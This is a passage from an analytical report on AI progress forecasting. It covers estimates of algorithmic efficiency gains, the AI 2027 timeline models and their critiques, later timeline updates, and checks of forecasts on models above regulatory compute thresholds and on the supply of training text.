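Another approach is to find the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure this way, using one particular weighting of the capability levels.

Such estimates can rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by the figures Anson Ho uses, took about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold each month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho sensibly treats this as an outlier, but it shows how unstable a trend fitted to a few record-setting models can be.

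This approach also measures how quickly developers can catch up with others, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among ten major developers and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Over roughly two years, that is 7× and 90× a year. Some of this probably comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, since the usual figures leave out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute.

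The improvement shared by the whole field was much smaller. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at 7.5× between the first and last parts of the period they studied, or about 3.4× a year. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

That share is probably too high. They report that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figure for Llama 2 and the centre of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 imply an increase of only about 320-fold. This is still far more than 7.5-fold, so their main conclusion holds, but better methods may account for more of the progress than they report.

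### Retraining models without the innovations

Experiments can separate the two causes directly by changing the method while keeping compute fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced individual components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes gave gains of less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time), gave an expected total of 21.7×. When the team tested the changes together, the total was only 7.9×, so some of their gains overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the team hadn't tested brought the total to 76×, still far below 22,000×.

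The explanation they propose is that some methods save more compute at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total, on a log scale |
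|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360×** | **100%** |

The second row is the switch from the 2020 "Kaplan" rule, under which developers put most extra compute into larger models, to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which they increase model size and data equally. Its benefit also depends on scale. Together, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

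The total is 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues say this leaves a gap of only 6.5× from the earlier figure of 22,000×, but that earlier figure covers only 2014 to 2023. Nine years at 2.1× a year gives about 800×, so the gap over the same period is closer to 28×. Better data and innovations they didn't test could account for some of that gap.

This result means that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. If a developer trained the same modern design every year with more compute, its efficiency would rise by 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an analyst could mistake the growing benefit of one old innovation for a steady supply of new ones. These gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

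The extrapolation is a serious weakness. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers. Scale-dependence can't explain everything either, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 though its training run was probably much smaller.

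### The contribution of better data

Better data could explain part of what Gundlach and colleagues left out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining seven training recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave an efficiency gain of 12×, and better recipes gave 3.7×.

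Multiplying these gains gives 44×, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data, a gain of 1.57× a year. The separate gains overlapped, as they did in the earlier experiments.

Better data may matter less for frontier models than for small ones. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. They also argue that many improvements in model design were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison of small runs can't show. Most of the collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, so progress from better data could run out unless developers find or generate good new text.

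### Does 3× a year still stand?

Epoch AI hasn't replaced its central estimate of 3× a year for pre-training. Its list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no newer overall figure, and its November 2026 dashboard gives growth rates for compute, chips and capability but not for software.

| Estimate | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models | 2.7× |
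| Mertens and colleagues | Scores of 809 models on one benchmark | about 3.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, three Llama families | 6× |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each capability level | about 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at small scale | 1.57× |

The experiments give lower rates than the historical data, as we'd expect if many gains appear only at large scale or come from methods that the experiments omitted. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mention a more direct comparison, in which better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. A halving time of six years therefore looks far too slow, although progress towards one fixed target may not reflect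 progress elsewhere.

3× a year is still a reasonable central figure for pre-training, but it could easily be 2× or 6×. It also shouldn't be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because some of the measured gain may depend on that growth.

### Why reasoning models complicate the figure

Post-training makes the total even harder to estimate, because public data on post-training compute is too sparse to fit a trend. The only published rate Anson Ho found is an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the guess might change from day to day.

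More data wouldn't solve the problem of definition, because a reasoning model's performance also depends on the compute it uses while answering. Suppose an old model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. A new one performs equally well after 10²⁴ FLOP of training but uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. The new model is ten times as efficient to train, but after a billion answers each, both models have used the same total compute, and from then on the new one uses more.

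The gain from better methods also varies by subject. Epoch AI's estimate that early reasoning methods were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute comes from science and mathematics benchmarks, and might not apply to writing or general knowledge.

For some questions, such as how many AI researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips, the compute needed to run a model matters more than the compute needed to train it. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That estimate is 3.2× a year, based on a small set of open-weight models over a short period. It is close to the 3× for pre-training partly by coincidence, because a method can reduce the compute needed to run a model without reducing the compute needed to train it.

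### Evidence that could separate the causes

Larger experiments would help most, and outside researchers could afford some of them. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours and costs about $14,000. Repeating Patel and Han's 49 combinations at that scale would cost roughly $700,000, not counting tuning. LSTMs would cost more because they run inefficiently on modern chips, but even a few runs would test the extrapolation that produced the 352× figure.

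Researchers could also look for events that changed a developer's compute without changing its methods, as Whitfill proposes. For example, a delayed data center might force a developer to train a smaller model than planned, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods. Comparing that model with others that used the same methods would show the effect of compute.

AI companies probably have better evidence, since they test new methods at several scales before a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their efficiency is growing. For that figure to be useful, the companies would also need to state the reference method, the scale, the test and whether it includes post-training. Results for one recipe at several sizes would be more useful, because outsiders could then estimate the benefit of compute at the frontier instead of relying on estimates from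 old Llama models.

A slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test of how much progress comes from better methods. If training compute stayed level for two years and capability kept rising at nearly the same pace, better methods would have to be the main cause. If progress slowed sharply, much of the progress that analysts now credit to better methods probably depended on having more compute each year.

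## From trends to a date for advanced AI

Extending a trend gives a date for advanced AI only after someone decides what level of the trend counts as advanced AI and whether its slope will change. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made the best-known attempt to state these assumptions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later because they allowed for a possible long delay.

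*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, estimates when a company would reach the story's first step, building a "superhuman coder". The company could then use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

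### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of their two models starts from METR's 80% time horizon and asks when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Median (80% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes (no interval) | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, after measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
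| Horizon needed | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years). Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| Shape of the curve | 45 to 50% for a constant doubling time, 40 to 45% for a shrinking one, 10% for a growing one | Judgement |
| Time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
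| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5× (2.5 to 40). Jurkovic: 5.5× (2 to 20) | Judgement |

Only the starting horizon is measured directly. Lifland thought a horizon of about six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its contractors are slower than those engineers.

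The last row of the table describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research as it approaches the milestone. The model assumes that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. So if algorithmic progress runs at 5.5 times its normal pace, overall progress runs at (5.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.25 times its normal pace.

### The calculation by hand

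The forecast counts working time, so a year is 2,000 hours and Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours. Starting from 15 minutes, or 0.25 hours, with a constant doubling time and no help from AI, the calculation is:

doublings needed = log₂(250 ÷ 0.25) = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

10 × 4.5 months = 45 months after March 2025, or December 2028

Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Months needed | Date |
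|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | December 2028 |
| Start from 30 minutes | 40 | July 2028 |
| Doubling time of 2.5 months | 25 | April 2027 |
| Doubling time of 9 months | 90 | September 2032 |
| Required horizon of 10 years | 73 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 | August 2027 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 71 | February 2031 |
| AI speeds up algorithms, from 1.1× now to 5.5× at the milestone | 32 | November 2027 |

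The starting horizon, which is the measured input, affects the date least. Doubling it brings the date forward by only one doubling time, whereas the judgements about pace and curve shape move the date by years. Even the 80-fold disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about the required horizon matters less than the uncertainty about the doubling time.

We can follow the full model more closely by adding the four months for speed and cost to the original 45, applying the AI speed-up to the total, and subtracting 1.2 months for the lead of unreleased models over released ones. This gives December 2027. Jurkovic's published median from this model was also 2027.

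The same method still works with newer data. METR's 27-hour horizon of November 2026 suggests a horizon of roughly 5.4 hours at 80% success. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the simple calculation puts it at 250 hours in July 2028 and ten years of work in June 2030.

### From a benchmark to the job

Lifland put more weight on a model meant to list what benchmarks leave out. The model starts when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human could average about that score given eight hours per problem. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each remaining gap between the benchmark and the job. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

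| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

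The model gave median dates of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch expected AI to close the gap in task length sooner than the other two did, and the forecasters had better data on that gap than on most of the others. FutureSearch's median was later because it expected the other gaps to take far longer to close.

Jurkovic's figure for working without feedback shows how the forecasters used evidence. Models' success on METR's messier tasks had lagged 7 to 15 months behind their success on cleaner ones, and another comparison suggested a gap of 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected progress on longer tasks to close about half of the gap and thought that training on easily checked tasks might help with the rest, so he settled on three months. Each step is reasonable, but someone else could use the same data to defend a figure several times larger.

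### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long examination of the model and its code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If t is the number of months since March 2025, the curve is:

horizon = 15 minutes ÷ (1 − t ÷ 45)^6.58

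At 45 months the formula divides by zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, each 10% shorter than the last, so infinitely many of them take only 45 months in total. That limit depends on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, but not on the starting horizon or the horizon needed. When a Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

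Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for expecting some acceleration. Horizons had recently been growing faster, and they thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal replied that neither reason supports this particular curve, and fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fit the data almost equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

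The model's RE-Bench forecast had even less connection to data. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which predicted a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026. But titotal found that the simulation never used this result. It used dates that each forecaster had chosen, with 80% intervals of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score, which they set at about 2.0; with a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5.

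titotal also ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. A coding error that the forecasters acknowledged that December probably explains the mismatch. They had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole multiplier grow. Halfway from 1.1× to 8.5×, it gave 3.06× instead of 1.87×. Run backwards, the faulty version falls below 1, which the intended version can't do. The error made the median about nine months too early.

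### The reply and the rebuilt model

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They also withdrew an argument about the shrinking delay between training and release, after titotal showed that a shrinking delay would make past progress look slower, not faster.

They kept their position on the main dispute, arguing that leaving out a factor because nobody has measured it is also a choice, and usually a worse one than estimating it. They still thought faster-than-exponential growth plausible, especially at long horizons, because extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than extending it from one day to ten. Lifland has said that anyone who starts the model from a far shorter horizon should lower the probability of the accelerating curve,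 which partly answers the nanosecond test. He also defended the assumed RE-Bench maximum, arguing that an unrestricted fit peaked at about 0.5 when known solutions already scored 1.0.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely each side thinks a forecast must match past data. titotal's standard is too strict if it rules out any estimate of AI's effect on AI research, an effect that could matter more than anything else in the model. But titotal was right that the simulation, even after thousands of runs, shows only what follows from the forecasters' opinions. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

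The later revisions support titotal's point, since they came much more from changes to the models than from changes in AI. In May 2025 Lifland changed how the models treat diminishing returns to research, among other things. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The AI Futures Project released a full rebuild in December. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model since *AI 2027* moved the median for full coding automration three to five years later, mainly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research.

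The rebuilt model has a simpler target, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model predicts when effective compute will reach the level needed for an automated coder, and originally used time horizons to set that level. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

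By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but much of the evidence comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity.

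### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

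The group gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. So its members agree more about automated research than about how soon AI would then surpass experts at the remaining tasks.

Their main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic, in which METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's version of the ECI gave a central estimate of 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it.

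Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The figure is easy to reproduce:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3× or as high as 3×. The same formula would then give an AI contribution of 1.2× or 2.6×. Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate of the total to 1.4× and the AI contribution to about 1.3×. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

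A speed-up of 1.7× was a surprise because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given it less than a 4% chance by November 2026. It would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. On other measures, progress had been slower than in the story, at about 75% of its pace in July, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

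The update uses several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
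| Apply a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks because the methods share evidence. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from what staff say about themselves, and a mistake in it would shift several dates together.

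The last method has another weakness. If the model gave an event less than a 4% chance and it happened, the model may be wrong, in which case the few runs that match the event aren't a good guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusion. Selecting runs that match 1.7× exactly also treats a rough guess as a measurement. A forecaster with strong reasons to expect a smaller speed-up should normally settle somewhere between the old expectation and the new estimate. The February date therefore deserves little weight, and the forecasters' overall predictions don't depend on it alone.

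Other readers of METR's report drew different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot, as the hand calculation shows.

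Mowshowitz's figure seems more reasonable than the group's. METR's evidence justifies moving forecasts earlier, but it concerns one company and well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't examine most of what METR found persuasive. Epoch AI's public scores showed no second acceleration up to June 2026.

### Twenty years apart

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, got much later dates from a panel in April and May 2026. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

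| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens this century | 2050 (median) |
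| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 (median) |

Comparing the panel's medians with the 2027 date for an AI researcher would be misleading, because automating one profession is easier than automating all of them. The AI Futures Project's broader milestone is a fairer match. It is harder than the panel's in that AI must beat top experts, not just the 90th percentile. But it is easier in that "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, whereas under the panel's "every", one profession that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years. Even so, the definitions are close enough that wording alone is unlikely to produce a gap of about 20 years.

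The difference in polling dates explains about a year of the gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and the AI Futures Project's own dates for a superhuman researcher moved by roughly a year between August and November. The gap was already large in the spring, when Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's was mid-2028.

The conditions shift the dates in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, which makes its dates earlier. If AI had a 60% chance of reaching a milestone in 2027 without a slowdown, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevented it, the overall chance would be 45%. In forecasts from 2025, allowing for politics, economics and other factors outside the models moved Lifland's date from 2028 to 2030 and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists government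 intervention, a crisis over Taiwan and trouble at the leading companies among its reasons for the later dates.

The panel's condition also makes its dates earlier, because it excludes the possibility that the milestone never arrives or comes after 2100. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that it arrives this century, with a median of 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. Without the condition, that forecaster's median would be later than 2050.

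Polling dates and the allowance for a slowdown account for perhaps three of the 20 years, and removing the panel's condition would widen the gap again somewhat. Most of the gap is therefore real disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to improve AI so quickly that the remaining professions follow within months or a few years. A panellist could expect automated AI research early and still answer 2050 if they thought that law, teaching or management depends on experience and feedback that faster AI research doesn't supply. The medians don't show how many panellists reason this way and how many expect slower progress everywhere.

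Recent experience favours earlier dates than the panel's. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and superforecasters had underestimated it by more. But the experts, who did better, gave the later of the panel's two dates. An error in an 18-month forecast is also weak evidence of how long the last and most difficult profession will take.

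## Forecasts made from public data, checked against what happened

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have reached their target dates or are close to them. Some extend a trend in public data, such as the number of very large models or the amount of text developers train them on. Others record what people expected AI to be able to do.

### How to score a forecast

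A forecast can be scored only if its question has one reasonable reading, a date and a source that will settle the answer, and the forecaster gives a probability or range. The claim "AI will soon be good at mathematics" meets none of these requirements, while the question "Will an AI system reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" lacks only the forecaster's probability.

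The most common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% gets:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Exaggerating confidence worsens the score on average. Someone who believes 80% and says so expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, but someone who believes 80% and says 100% expects 0.20. The log score, another common rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

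The simplest test of forecast ranges is whether 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. Very wide intervals would pass that test too easily, so the interval score adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the interval. A forecast of 12 to 38 models scores 26 if the true number is 20, and 26 + 20 × 2 = 66 if it is 10.

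### How many models are above the legal thresholds?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law classes such a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. California's law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers above that level must publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The number of models above each threshold therefore affects how much work regulators have.

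Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of each year's largest training run. It multiplies hardware spending by performance per dollar and run length, which gives growth of 4.6× a year in the median scenario. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as it was from 2010 to 2024. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release, draws that many from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

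Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and ten models come within a factor of ten of it, which puts them above 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later the largest run uses 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 46 times that threshold, and many more developers can reach 10²⁶. The number of models above the threshold can therefore grow quickly even if the number of companies at the frontier stays the same.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start instead from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

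| Forecast | Date | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | End of 2025 | 32 to 64 | 3 to 11 |
| Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | End of 2026 | 51 to 119 | 12 to 38 |
| Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI (median scenario) | Start of 2026 | | about 10 |
| Epoch AI (median scenario) | Start of 2027 | | about 30 |
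| Epoch AI (median scenario) | Start of 2030 | | over 200 |

Epoch AI also gives a conservative scenario with about 10 models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027 and an aggressive one with about 80. It gives no probability for the range between them, so the interval score can't be applied.

Both teams tested their methods on past years. Epoch AI found that its two-year projections missed by five models on average and its five-year projections by 8.5. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained all the historical counts they checked for 2020 to 2023. Their test was easier to pass because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, and because four of their 12 checks on fixed thresholds were for levels that no model had yet reached, where the method predicted zero.

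Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP looks sound so far. Epoch AI had counted 33 such models by mid-2025, which was already within the range forecast for the end of that year.

The forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP look too high. Epoch AI has published estimates above that level for four models: Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶), GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10²⁶) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) in its mid-2026 capability data, and GPT-6 Astra since then. That is well below the projected 30 and below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026.

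However, the count omits at least 18 leading releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI between March 2025 and June 2026, because the same data has no compute estimates for them. They include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all 18 were above 10²⁶, the total would be 22. That is probably too high for the period, since several of these releases are likely to be further-trained versions of the same base model, and the forecasts count all versions of a base model as one. But the total leaves out everything released after June 2026 except Astra.

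The gaps also undermine an assumption in Epoch AI's method. The method projected the number of notable models with a compute estimate, which had grown 18% a year since 2010. If companies stop disclosing the details that analysts need, the count will fall below the projection even when companies train as many large models as predicted.

We can get a better idea of the true number by checking the first step of the projection. Growth of 4.6× a year from Grok 3 in February 2025 would have brought the largest run to about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ is about a quarter of that, which puts it about 11 months behind the projection. If the rest of the distribution is equally late, the count at the start of 2027 should be near the 10 or so models that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2026. That would match its conservative scenario and fall just below Kumar and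 Manning's range. The delay would be shorter if some company has completed a larger run than Astra's without revealing its size.

Scarce chips and reasoning methods that needed little compute caused much of the delay, as well as GPT-5's small training run. Neither forecast allowed for a year in which the leading company's flagship model would use less training compute than its predecessor.

Revisions can also change the count. In mid-2025 Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. Its 2026 capability data puts GPT-4.5 about six times higher, which moves it above California's threshold. The same data gives no figure for Opus 4, so a count of published estimates no longer includes it. A Brookings explainer says that no current model meets the threshold, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above existing models. That can't be right if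 Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly correct, since GPT-4 was already within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of regulated models steadier. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. But a regulator would then need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often withhold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

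### Did developers run out of text?

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and the supply of such text grows much more slowly than the training runs. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text existed and projected how much the largest models would need, using both the past growth of datasets and the growth of compute. They concluded that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

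Villalobos and colleagues published a revised paper under the same main title in 2024. It estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, models would use all of that text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date.

The estimate rose because of two findings about training. The 2022 paper had treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources, which limited the total to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that well-filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Further experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss of performance, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five, bringing it to 100 to 250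 trillion tokens.

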